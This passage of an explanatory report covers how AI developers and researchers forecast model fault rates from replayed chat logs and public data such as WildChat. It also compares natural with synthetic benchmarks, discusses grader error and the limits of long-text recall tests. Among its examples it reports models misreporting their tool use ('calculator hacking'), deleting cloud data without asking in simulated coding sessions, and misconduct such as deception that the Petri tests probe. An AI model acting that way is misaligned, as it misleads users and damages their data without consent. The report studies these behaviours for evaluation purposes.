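In 8 of the 11 fault categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. This was true in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in their pipeline, which matters most when there is little real change to detect. But a developer can't know before release which categories will change by that much. The 92% figure has the same limitation, because the researchers could select those 13 comparisons only after seeing the real rates.

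### Why calculator hacking escaped the forecast

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found it when they ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, so the method would have caught it before release. The new model produced the behaviour in response to ordinary requests, so the old conversations did not need to contain it. This is the best evidence that replaying real traffic can reveal something nobody was looking for, though it covers only one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect.

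The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting calculator hacking. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about three.

There are two possible sources for such an error. GPT-5.4's users might have brought different conversations from GPT-5.2's users, or the simulated product might have differed from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment as well. These invented rates show how the method works:

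| How GPT-5.4's replies came about | Faults per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Simulated, with GPT-5.2's prefixes (the forecast) | 12 |
| Simulated, with GPT-5.4's prefixes | 10 |
| Real use | 30 |

The first two rows differ only in the prefixes, so the old prefixes make the forecast too high by a factor of 1.2. The last two rows have the same kind of prefixes but different environments, so the simulated environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of three. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 2.5, so the final error alone can make the simulation look more faithful than it is.

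In the real data, flaws in the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a setup they have since changed. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will do. But real prefixes were not enough for a good forecast, because the model's behaviour also depends on the system around it.

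Repairing a simulator can make its earlier forecasts harder to check. In its system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because the pipeline had changed too much. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own prefixes, the median error was again a factor of 1.5, and noise could explain only some of the errors. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. Given the earlier forecast of 1.7, that zero is worth checking against real traffic.

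The same document describes a more successful use in a harder setting, in which OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding sessions, with another model supplying the tool results. In the simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of the model's real use inside the company found increases of similar size.

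### WildChat as a public substitute

Only the developer has logs like these, but outsiders can use public collections, the best known of which is *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by putting two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024. Visitors needed no account but had to agree twice to the publication of their conversations. The collection contains 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages, from about 205,000 IP addresses.

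The conversations are natural text, but the people who had them are not a representative sample of chatbot users. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site used mainly by programmers, and links on Reddit brought in particular communities. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity also attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid writing on a site that required registration. At least one of two automatic classifiers marked 10.5% of user messages as toxic. One prompt, copied from the internet to get sexual stories out of the model, occurs 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users. *WildVis* (2024), which introduced a tool for exploring chat logs, found a cluster of conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

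Researchers often filter the data, which changes the population again. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from 478,498 English conversations, removed immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and then drew a random sample of 100,000. This filtering is sensible for studying how ordinary conversations go wrong, but a failure rate from the sample applies only to the kinds of conversation that were kept, not to everything people typed into the chatbot.

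WildChat still gives a rough idea of which faults will be common in models released two or three years later, and a weak indication of which model will be better. Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations. The forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 with recent private data. The forecasts also correctly picked which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

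Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and some of the graders rely on it. For example, a claim counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knows it is untrue. Without the reasoning, the average error in the honesty-related categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that chance could explain.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that 95% of forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also used WildChat to rank models by how often each showed a given fault. The average rank correlation with real use was 0.57, which is well above zero, but many pairs of models were still in the wrong order. A companion post covers five models and 19 categories, so its figures are not comparable with the paper's.

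The forecasts were much worse for six faults that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks of many steps. Errors were about 37 times as large for these faults as in the other categories. That number may exaggerate the typical gap, since a ratio between two rates becomes very large when one of them is close to zero. But a large gap is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The true rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than OpenAI's coding product, so forecasts from WildChat might be even worse for coding agents.

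Calculator hacking is one of the six, yet GPT-5.1 showed it on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in real use. An old request for arithmetic is apparently enough to trigger it. WildChat has no comparable request to trigger a fault that appears only in the fortieth step of a software task.

### How rare a failure can a sample reveal?

Suppose that 100,000 regenerated replies contain no case of some fault. The best single estimate of its rate is then zero, but the true rate may well be higher. If it is p, the chance that n independent replies contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

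(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three". *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form, an interval from 0 to −log(α)/n, where α is the accepted risk of error. For n = 100,000, the upper limit is 3 cases per 100,000 replies. A product that sends a hundred million replies a day could produce 3,000 cases of a fault that never appeared in the test.

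An old warning in medicine is that a trial with no complications does not prove a treatment safe. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a classic statement of it in 1983. Still, a sample with no faults does rule out high fault rates. In an example from *SignalCount* (2026), a fault with a rate of 1% would be absent from a sample of 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts.

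If a failure happens once in ten million replies, a sample of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it, and a sample of a million has about a 10% chance. OpenAI says its experiments could measure failures only down to a rate of one in 200,000 messages. For grave failures that are rarer, it still relies on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and other targeted tests.

A single odd reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to miss, so finding an unknown kind of fault takes several cases. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. They allowed for up to ten such kinds and wanted at most a 5% risk of missing any, which leaves 0.5% for each. A fault with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should occur about 20 times in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than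 ten times. The audit found nothing new, so they concluded that no unknown kind of misalignment was more common than 2.86 per 100,000. This conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a fault with at least ten cases, and the evidence for that is mainly its one success with calculator hacking.

The grader's accuracy also affects which rates a sample can rule out. If a grader recognises only half of the true cases and finds none in a sample of 100,000, the true rate could be as high as 6 per 100,000, instead of 3 with a grader that recognises them all.

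Testers can look for rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If one type of conversation is 50 times as common in the sample as in real use, each case found there gets a fiftieth of the usual weight. Williams and colleagues suggest this as future work. The method helps only if the tester knows which conversations are risky, and it can't find a failure that depends on a feature the old prefixes never involve.

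### Causes, answers and changing use

Natural text is weak evidence about why a model's behaviour changed. In WildChat, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to OpenAI's 27 June model update. But they also suspended their GPT-4 chatbot from July to October, so the mix of models changed at almost the same time. Users' requests may have changed as well.

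Replaying the same prefixes with two models removes both of those problems. It would still take minimal pairs to find out what in a conversation triggers a fault, such as lying about tools. Changes over time are hard to interpret even in recent private data. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so the variation is not all due to users.

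Real requests also come without reference answers. A Wikipedia sentence with the year hidden has one right answer, but a request for advice about a difficult colleague has none to compare a reply with, so the tester has to use a judge, and judges disagree. In WildChat, one toxicity classifier marked 8.1% of user messages as toxic and the other marked 6.1%, but both marked only 3.7%. When Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one classifier had marked, most were toxic, so each classifier had missed many real cases.

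With rare faults, false alarms can be worse than misses. If a grader catches a share s of the true cases and wrongly marks a share f of the other replies, the measured rate is

s × p + f × (1 − p).

If a fault has a true rate of 2 per 100,000, and a grader catches 80% of cases but raises a false alarm on 5 replies per 100,000, the measured rate is 6.6 per 100,000, and about three quarters of it is false alarms. Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release would not reveal the problem, because the same grader makes the same mistakes on real traffic. The two rates could agree while both were more than three times too high. OpenAI validated its graders before using them, but acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 system card that the one for fabricated facts is more prone to false alarms.

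Privacy limits who can collect natural text and what it contains. OpenAI doesn't release the conversations behind its forecasts, so outsiders can't repeat the main study. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots develops, faced the same restriction with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and repeated its analyses on a larger release of WildChat. In WildChat, it could link a person's conversations only by scrambled internet addresses, and it advises caution about the results for individual users. People who have agreed that strangers may read their messages probably leave out some of the medical, legal or personal questions they would ask in private.

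Publishing test material creates a risk of contamination, where a model has already been trained on it. The risk is real for WildChat because Zhao and colleagues offered it as training data and trained a chatbot on it themselves. They kept 14,743 conversations out of the public release for the WildBench benchmark. A model trained on the rest might reproduce the style of the old replies, or handle the requests it has seen better than new ones. Private logs are safer but can also be contaminated, since OpenAI's sample comes from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models.

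Even a perfect sample goes out of date. A new model or tool changes what people ask for, and a news event or the start of a school term may too. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing prefixes from the most recent traffic, although that can't supply requests for a feature that doesn't exist yet. They also warn that their results from fairly similar models in one series are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Continuing to collect data doesn't guarantee a better sample either. The larger WildChat release runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes of traffic that isn't conversation, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* left out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of it.

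## Do the two kinds of probe agree about the same models?

Few researchers have tested the same models with both kinds of probe. Most of them did so before 2025, with models that hardly anyone would now choose for a product, so their figures are out of date. Their designs are still useful because they show several ways two tests can disagree. The tests may give a model different scores, rank a group of models differently, or imply different rates of some behaviour in use.

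The "natural" text in these comparisons also varies. In some, people wrote it for their own purposes. In others, researchers or paid workers wrote it for the test, so both sides are synthetic in the sense used here.

### The same facts in sentences and templates

Shaier and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested 16 models of the BERT generation, which fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it. Four of their ten probe sets form two matched pairs, one from Google-RE and one from T-REx, and each pair presents the same facts once in natural sentences and once in templates. Each model chose from a list of all the possible answers in the set and scored a point if its first choice was right.

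| | Natural sentence | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, average of 16 models | 9.4% | 2.5% |
| T-REx, average of 16 models | 21% | 11% |
| Google-RE, BERT-large | 27% | 11% |
| T-REx, BERT-large | 72% or 56% | 30% |

The last row has two figures because the paper's text and results table differ. The text gives BERT-large's score on the natural sentences as 72%, which makes the drop 42 points, and the table gives 56%, which makes it 26 points, so the score fell sharply in either case.

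The evidence about rankings is weaker. On Google-RE, BERT-large, BERT-base, ALBERT-large and ALBERT-base came first, second, fourth and fifth with both natural sentences and templates, and the correlation between the two orders, calculated from the ranks in the paper's tables, is roughly 0.8. But some models moved several places. Bioformer, a model trained only on biomedical text, fell from seventh with natural sentences to fifteenth with templates, while RoBERTa-base rose from twelfth to seventh.

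The large changes in rank happened mostly among models that could hardly do the template task. RoBERTa-large ranked ninth with 0.42% of answers right, and the last three models each got 0.098%. With about 6,100 prompts, the difference between ninth and sixteenth place is about 20 right answers. Very low scores also affect another of the paper's findings, that larger models always beat their smaller versions on natural text but sometimes lost to them on templates. On a set of biomedical facts, for example, ALBERT-base got 0.3% right and ALBERT-large got 0.1%.

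Both kinds of probe showed the real differences between models. The three models trained only on biomedical text took the first three places on every biomedical set, whether the set used templates or sentences from research abstracts.

Shaier and colleagues also found that models give the same answer more often with templates than with natural sentences. Bio ClinicalBERT, for instance, gave its most common answer about 40% more often with templates. This makes sense because only the name changes from one template prompt to the next, so a model that doesn't recognise the name has no other basis for changing its answer.

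### Do natural sentences give the answer away?

Shaier and colleagues conclude that natural text is the better way to measure how much a model knows, because it gives a higher lower bound. That follows only if a right answer must come from the model's memory. If the sentence contains clues to the answer, a model can answer correctly without having learned the fact, so its score is no longer a lower bound on what it knows.

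*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) tested the effect of such clues by adding a passage of context to LAMA's prompts. Models got 30.36% right with the prompt alone and 41.44% with the passage. When the researchers hid the answer wherever it appeared in the passage, accuracy was 35.66%, so nearly half the gain remained.

They then separated the passages by whether the hidden answer could be worked out from the remaining text. Adding context raised accuracy by 21.24 points (from 39.58% to 60.82%) when it could, and by 6.99 points (from 28.84% to 35.83%) when it couldn't. Clues in the surrounding text therefore matter a good deal. These numbers can't be subtracted from those of Shaier and colleagues, because this experiment kept the template and added a passage, while theirs replaced the template with a sentence.

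Another possibility is that BERT had already filled in some of these blanks during training. It learned by predicting hidden words in a collection that included Wikipedia, which is also the source of the natural sentences in Google-RE and T-REx.

Shaier and colleagues guarded against this in a new biomedical set, LIPID, which uses only abstracts submitted after December 2021, later than any of the models. Bioformer still chose the right chemical 43% of the time and the right gene 38% of the time, compared with 3.7% and 0.6% on the two biomedical template sets. Memorised sentences can't explain the higher scores, but LIPID also tests different facts from the template sets, and its sentences may still contain clues. The researchers removed sentences with brackets because an abbreviation often gives away the hidden name. But in one of their examples, the model has to name the gene that encodes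 "the amyloid precursor protein", and the answer, APP, is the protein's initials.

A simple check would be to replace Tan Jiexi's name in the Wikipedia sentence with an invented one. If a model still chose the singer's true birth year as often as before, it must have been inferring the year from the rest of the sentence. Until someone measures this, the drop in performance from sentences to templates is best treated as a mixture of three effects in unknown proportions: unfamiliar wording, missing clues and the loss of a familiar sentence.

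### Concurrence between benchmarks

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced a measure called concurrence for whether two benchmarks favour the same methods. For a set of modelling approaches A, let P₁ and P₂ be their scores on benchmarks B₁ and B₂. Then

CONCUR(B₁, B₂; A) = CORR(P₁, P₂),

where CORR is a correlation. The usual choice is Kendall's τ, which compares the approaches two at a time:

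τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Six approaches make 15 pairs. If two benchmarks order 12 of the pairs the same way and three differently, τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.6 means 80% and a τ of 0 means 50%, as expected by chance.

An approach here is a model design and a training method. Researchers train and test it separately on each benchmark, so concurrence doesn't compare a single trained model's results on two probes. It still gives evidence about whether two benchmarks would lead a developer to the same choice.

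In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) measured concurrence for compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. They used two rule-generated datasets, SCAN (which uses artificial commands) and COGS, and two written by people, GeoQuery and Spider, where the task is to turn questions into database queries. Each dataset had several splits, or ways of dividing it into training and test items, making 18 in all. Six approaches, now historical, were tested on every split.

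| Pairs of splits | Average τ | Share of approaches in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Both written by people | 0.54 | 77% |
| Both generated by rules | 0.22 | 61% |
| One of each | 0.19 | 60% |
| The same split, trained again from a different random start | 0.76 | 88% |

The last row is a practical upper limit on agreement, since even repeating the same test changed some of the order. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of different splits reached a τ of 0.7.

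Most of this apparent evidence that synthetic tests rank methods differently from natural ones is about SCAN. Eight of the ten rule-generated splits come from that dataset, so 64 of the 80 mixed pairs involve it. COGS, the other synthetic dataset, had the highest agreement with the rest. In a further experiment, where each dataset's test items were longer than its training items, τ was 0.54 between COGS and GeoQuery but only 0.23 between the two human-written datasets. It was close to zero between SCAN and each of the other three.

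SCAN's low concurrence may be partly due to its being too hard. On one split, T5 scored 95% and none of the other five approaches exceeded 0.4%, so the order of those five is nearly meaningless. But difficulty is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Sun and colleagues found practically no relation between average score and concurrence across all pairs (r = 0.026).

They also replaced certain words in three of the datasets with invented strings, leaving everything else unchanged. Approaches that began from a pretrained model got much worse, while those trained from scratch did not. The τ between the original and altered versions of a split was 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery, about 0.6 for COGS and below 0.3 for SCAN. Some of the pretrained models' advantage therefore came from prior exposure to the words, so a ranking based on real words reflects that exposure as well as the skill the test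 is supposed to measure.

### When synthetic and natural questions do agree

Liu and colleagues had found far more agreement in a study of 20 question-answering approaches from 2016 to 2020. Their comparison of NaturalQuestions with SQuAD fits the distinction between natural and synthetic text unusually well, because the questions in NaturalQuestions come from search logs, while paid workers wrote those in SQuAD after reading a Wikipedia passage. The τ between the two sets was 0.84, so about 92% of pairs of approaches ranked in the same order on both.

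Tests made by hiding a word in existing text also agreed well with SQuAD, with a τ of at least 0.85 for three of the five. The researchers also built synthetic benchmarks that had little linguistic structure but ranked the approaches much as human-written questions did.

Not all synthetic benchmarks agree with human-written ones. bAbI, which generates its stories and questions from a simulated toy world, had low concurrence with the human-written sets. Liu and colleagues started from that failure and kept looking until they had synthetic benchmarks that did agree. They concluded that a synthetic benchmark agrees only if it tests something that human-written questions also test, such as recognising a paraphrase or matching words between question and passage.

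That seems to explain both studies better than the origin of the text alone. It would explain why COGS, in which models turn English sentences into logical formulas, agrees with GeoQuery better than SCAN does. It also suggests checking whether the real task needs the same skill before trusting a synthetic ranking.

### Bias in one sentence and in a whole story

Researchers often measure social bias with short, contrived items, which Lum, Anthis and colleagues call "trick tests" in *Bias in Language Models* (2024). Lum and colleagues asked whether a developer who picked the model that scored least biased on these tests would also get the least biased model for realistic writing tasks.

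One trick test uses sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks who "he" refers to. It compares the model's confidence in the right answer when the sentence fits a gender stereotype with its confidence when "she" replaces "he". The other gives the model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and compares the probabilities it gives to male and female next words.

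For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and short exercises for learners of English. Each text was about a person in one of 40 occupations, and the researchers counted its pronouns to decide whether the person was male or female. They used three measures. If pₘ and p_f are the shares of male and female characters for an occupation, then over O occupations

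skew = (1/O) Σ (pₘ − p_f) and neutrality = (1/O) Σ |pₘ − p_f|.

The third measure, stereotype, is the average difference between the share of characters who fit the stereotype and the share who go against it. Suppose a model makes 90% of engineers and 10% of nurses male. Its skew is 0 because the male majority among engineers cancels the female majority among nurses, but its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8. The same stories can therefore make a model look perfectly fair or very biased, depending on the measure.

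Lum and colleagues tested seven models, three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama-2 models, the middle size, with 13 billion parameters, was least biased on all three trick-test measures. The realistic tests gave nine comparisons, three measures for each of three writing tasks. The middle size was least biased in only two of them, neutrality in the English exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. A size picked at random would be least biased in three of the nine on average. The researchers describe the Flan-PaLM results as similar.

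Nine comparisons between three models can't rule out a moderate relationship. If choosing by the trick tests gave the right model half the time, and the nine comparisons were independent, a result this poor would still occur about one time in eleven. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) report in a revised version of the paper that standard bias measures did not correlate significantly with measures taken from longer outputs, and that choosing a model by the standard measures was again no better than chance.

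Results also differed between the realistic tasks. A model that was relatively fair in stories was not reliably fair in descriptions of product users. No single trick test could have matched all three tasks, so contrived wording doesn't fully explain why the trick tests failed to match them. A company that wants a model to write bedtime stories would need to measure bias on that task.

The researchers wrote the realistic prompts themselves and acknowledge that they did not base the wording on a systematic review of how people ask for such texts. The study is therefore about realistic tasks more than natural text. A test on real requests for stories might produce yet another order.

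### Reading tests written by a model

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares tests written by people with tests written by GPT-4-Turbo. The human-written tests are CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands negation, and DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities. Paid workers wrote the questions in both, based on Wikipedia passages. GPT-4-Turbo wrote new questions of the same kinds, and small edits to go with them.

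The instructions for human writers didn't work well on the model, so the researchers wrote new prompts. They had the model generate eight questions per passage and used further model calls to filter out bad ones. One of the researchers applied the original rules and judged 72.8% of the final CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen language researchers then compared human-written and model-written questions without being told which were which. They accepted the model-written questions slightly more often (64.5% against 58.1% for CondaQA, and 81.2% against 78.1% for DROP).

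To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only valid machine-written items for which at least two of three people agreed on the answer. The CondaQA scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP scores include partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, machine | Gain | DROP, human | DROP, machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 3.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 22.5 |
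| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 14.3 | 61.7 | 84.8 | 23.1 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 10.7 | 74.3 | 90.9 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 0.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 5.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 | 17.9 |

Every model scored higher on the machine-written questions, though for Llama on CondaQA the difference is negligible. A stricter measure counts a CondaQA question only if the model answers it correctly for the original passage and three edited ones. By that measure, Llama did worse on the machine-written questions (36.4%) than on the human-written ones (51.2%).

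The five models rank in the same order on both versions of DROP, even though its score gains are far larger than CondaQA's. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last place to first, and the rank correlation between the versions is −0.3. A tester who used the machine-written DROP questions would have overestimated every model but still picked the right one, while one who used the machine-written CondaQA questions would have got scores closer to those on the other version but picked a different model.

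Chance could account for some of the changes in rank on CondaQA. All five models are within eight points of each other on the machine-written version. The researchers collected 1,242 answers, three for each item, so there were only about 414 machine-written items across both datasets, including edits.

Selection may also explain part of the large gap on DROP. Its human writers had to produce questions that an older model, BiDAF, could not answer, but GPT-4-Turbo's questions did not have to meet that requirement. Discarding machine-written questions on which people disagreed probably made that version even easier. The results fit the researchers' view that validity doesn't guarantee difficulty, but they don't show that human authorship caused the gap.

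The CondaQA results don't fit well with another possible explanation, that a model finds questions easier if it wrote them itself. GPT-4-Turbo gained only 3 points there, while GPT-4o gained 14.3.

### The close match between WildChat and Petri

The best agreement so far is between two very different tests. In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, then asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply that contained something misaligned, without giving it a list of faults. They compared each model's rate of flagged replies with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenes.

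The Petri scores came from a chart in an essay by Jan Leike. Some models on the chart were unlabelled, so their names had to be inferred from their release dates. Eleven models appeared in both sets of scores. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. One model's rank differed by two places between the sets, and two others differed by one place each.

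This is surprising because most of the WildChat conversations are short and ordinary, while Petri's scenes are long and designed to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but say they don't know which is correct.

The more hopeful possibility is that ordinary conversations reveal a model's general disposition. A model that behaves well when someone asks for help with an email may also behave well in a dangerous scenario. If so, an outsider could learn something about rare, serious failures from a cheap test on public data.

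The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score also mostly reflects common faults, such as invented facts, badly judged refusals or doing whatever the user asks. If model A shows 90 common faults and one grave fault, while model B shows 60 common faults and five grave faults, B has the better total even though it commits grave faults five times as often. Any two tests dominated by common faults would agree that B is better, but neither ranking would be a guide to how often the models commit grave faults.

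Petri scores many kinds of behaviour separately, so someone could test this by ranking models only on the serious ones. If the ranking still matched WildChat, that would support the hopeful explanation.

Release dates may also contribute to the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll found a similar trend over time in both sets of scores. If each generation of models improves on the last in most respects, two different tests will produce similar rankings just because newer models do better on both. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter test of whether the probes agree.

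Another concern is that the judge, GPT-5.4, may rate behaviour more highly when it follows OpenAI's policies, and some of the models it assessed were OpenAI's own. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the test with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same order of all 15 models, with a correlation of 0.971 and only 5 of 105 pairs reversed, so the result doesn't depend on one particular judge. But this is weak evidence about favouritism, because o3 is also an OpenAI model. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against it, since a strong preference for OpenAI's models should have made the WildChat ranking differ from one produced elsewhere. Repeating the test with a judge from a third company would give stronger evidence.

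### Scores, rankings and rates

These studies measured different kinds of agreement, and only the comparison of WildChat with real ChatGPT use concerns rates.

| Comparison | Scores | Rankings | Rates in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE sentences and templates (Shaier and colleagues) | 9.4% and 2.5% on average | Correlation of roughly 0.8 | Not measured |
| Human-written and rule-generated datasets (Sun and colleagues) | Different tasks | 60% of pairs in the same order | Not measured |
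| Trick tests and writing tasks, Llama-2 (Lum and colleagues) | Different tasks | Same best model in 2 of 9 comparisons | Not measured |
| Human and machine DROP (Gill and colleagues) | 17 to 24 points apart | 10 of 10 pairs in the same order | Not measured |
| Human and machine CondaQA (Gill and colleagues) | 0 to 14 points apart | 4 of 10 pairs in the same order | Not measured |
| WildChat and Petri (Sheahan and Carroll) | Different scales | 53 of 55 pairs in the same order | Not measured |
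| WildChat and ChatGPT use (Sheahan and Carroll) | Not applicable | Average correlation of 0.57 for a single fault | 95% of forecasts within a factor of about 11 |

A test can get every rank right and every rate wrong. It can also come close on every rate and still put two similar models the wrong way round. Here are three invented models and two tests, with all figures in faults per 100,000 replies:

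| Model | Real use | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 14 |
| B | 12 | 1,200 | 11 |
| C | 40 | 4,000 | 35 |

Test 1 ranks the models in the same order as real use but overstates each rate a hundredfold. Staged scenes are likely to overstate rates because they present tempting situations far more often than users do. Test 2 is within a factor of 1.4 of the real rate for every model, but a developer relying on it would wrongly choose B over A.

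The 0.973 correlation between WildChat and Petri doesn't mean that Petri's scores predict how often users will meet a fault. It also doesn't carry over to particular faults, where WildChat's rankings of five OpenAI models had an average correlation of only 0.57 with real use. The 0.973 comes from a wide range of models from four companies, which are easier to rank than five from one company. But someone deciding whether to replace a recent model with its successor usually has the harder task of comparing two similar models on the one or two faults that matter.

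## When do structural tests pass although behaviour has changed?

Before developers replace a model or change the software around it, they normally run their old tests on the new version. If the new version passes, its behaviour may not have changed in any way that matters, or the tests may not detect the change. In the clinic example, the JSON checker would give the same result before and after the model started copying the wrong dates.

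Recall from long texts is the clearest case, because researchers have given the same models both a simple structural test and realistic tasks. Accounts of faults in ChatGPT and Claude are harder to interpret, but they concern products people were using at the time.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Kamradt published as a program called *Needle In A Haystack*, checks whether a model can find an unrelated statement (the needle) placed in a long document (the haystack). The tester asks the model about the needle, varying its position and the length of the haystack to find out where recall fails. According to Haize Labs' *The Thorn in a HaizeStack Test for Long-Context Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the original haystack was a collection of Paul Graham's essays, and the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park on a sunny day.

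A needle-in-a-haystack test is close to a structure-only test. If the needle recommended a museum instead of a sandwich, the test would still measure the effects of length and position. Arbitrary content is also useful because a model may answer questions about real people and events from what it learned in training, without reading the document, as *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out. That study inserted invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's novels, so that a model could find the answers only in the text.

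The needle in the basic test is easy to find because it has nothing to do with the essays around it, and a question about the best thing to do in San Francisco repeats several of its words. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes the basic test as largely saturated, meaning that nearly all recent models get top marks, but reports that models still rely heavily on matching words and do much worse when the relevant information is scattered over many places. To prevent word matching, its researchers wrote needles that share no keywords with the question. A needle might mention a beagle while the question asks about a dog.

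### Why a correlation of 0.8 can be little help

In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested how well synthetic tasks predict performance on realistic long-text tasks. They ran 59 models, none of them current, on synthetic recall and six kinds of realistic task, including summarising legal documents, answering questions about novels and writing answers with citations. For 35 of the models, they calculated rank correlations between the synthetic and realistic tasks on inputs of about 131,000 tokens, and no synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8.

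A correlation just under 0.8 sounds respectable, but saturation can make it misleading. In this invented example, four of five models tie with a perfect needle score:

| Model | Realistic task, % | Rank | Needle test, % | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 100 | 2.5 |
| B | 52 | 2 | 100 | 2.5 |
| C | 45 | 3 | 100 | 2.5 |
| D | 31 | 4 | 100 | 2.5 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 0.71, and all of it comes from model E. The needle test identifies the one model that can't handle long texts at all, but it doesn't help choose between A and D, even though A scores almost twice as high on the realistic task. Yen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real scores, with most models either perfect or close to zero on the original needle test.

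RULER, a collection of synthetic long-text tasks, includes a version of the test that surrounds the target needle with similar ones. A model then has to work out which of these sentences answers the question, and can't succeed just by noticing the one odd sentence. Models' scores were spread much more evenly between 0% and 100% than on the test without these distractors, and they tracked scores on the realistic tasks better.

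Yen and colleagues got the best predictions from questions that a model had to answer from a set of Wikipedia passages. They searched for each question and added passages that were relevant but didn't contain the answer. Scores on one of these tasks were almost linearly related to scores on questions about novels. The researchers recommend such tasks for quick checks during development, because they are nearly as easy to control as the needle test and harder to saturate.

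The needle test also missed large changes within a single model as its input grew. The table gives scores for five models at about 8,000 and 131,000 tokens. The citation score averages answer correctness and citation quality.

| Model | Needle, short | Needle, long | Citations, short | Citations, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 100 | 44.3 | 7.5 |
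| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 36.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 96.8 | 36.2 | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2-57B | 100 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 1.1 |

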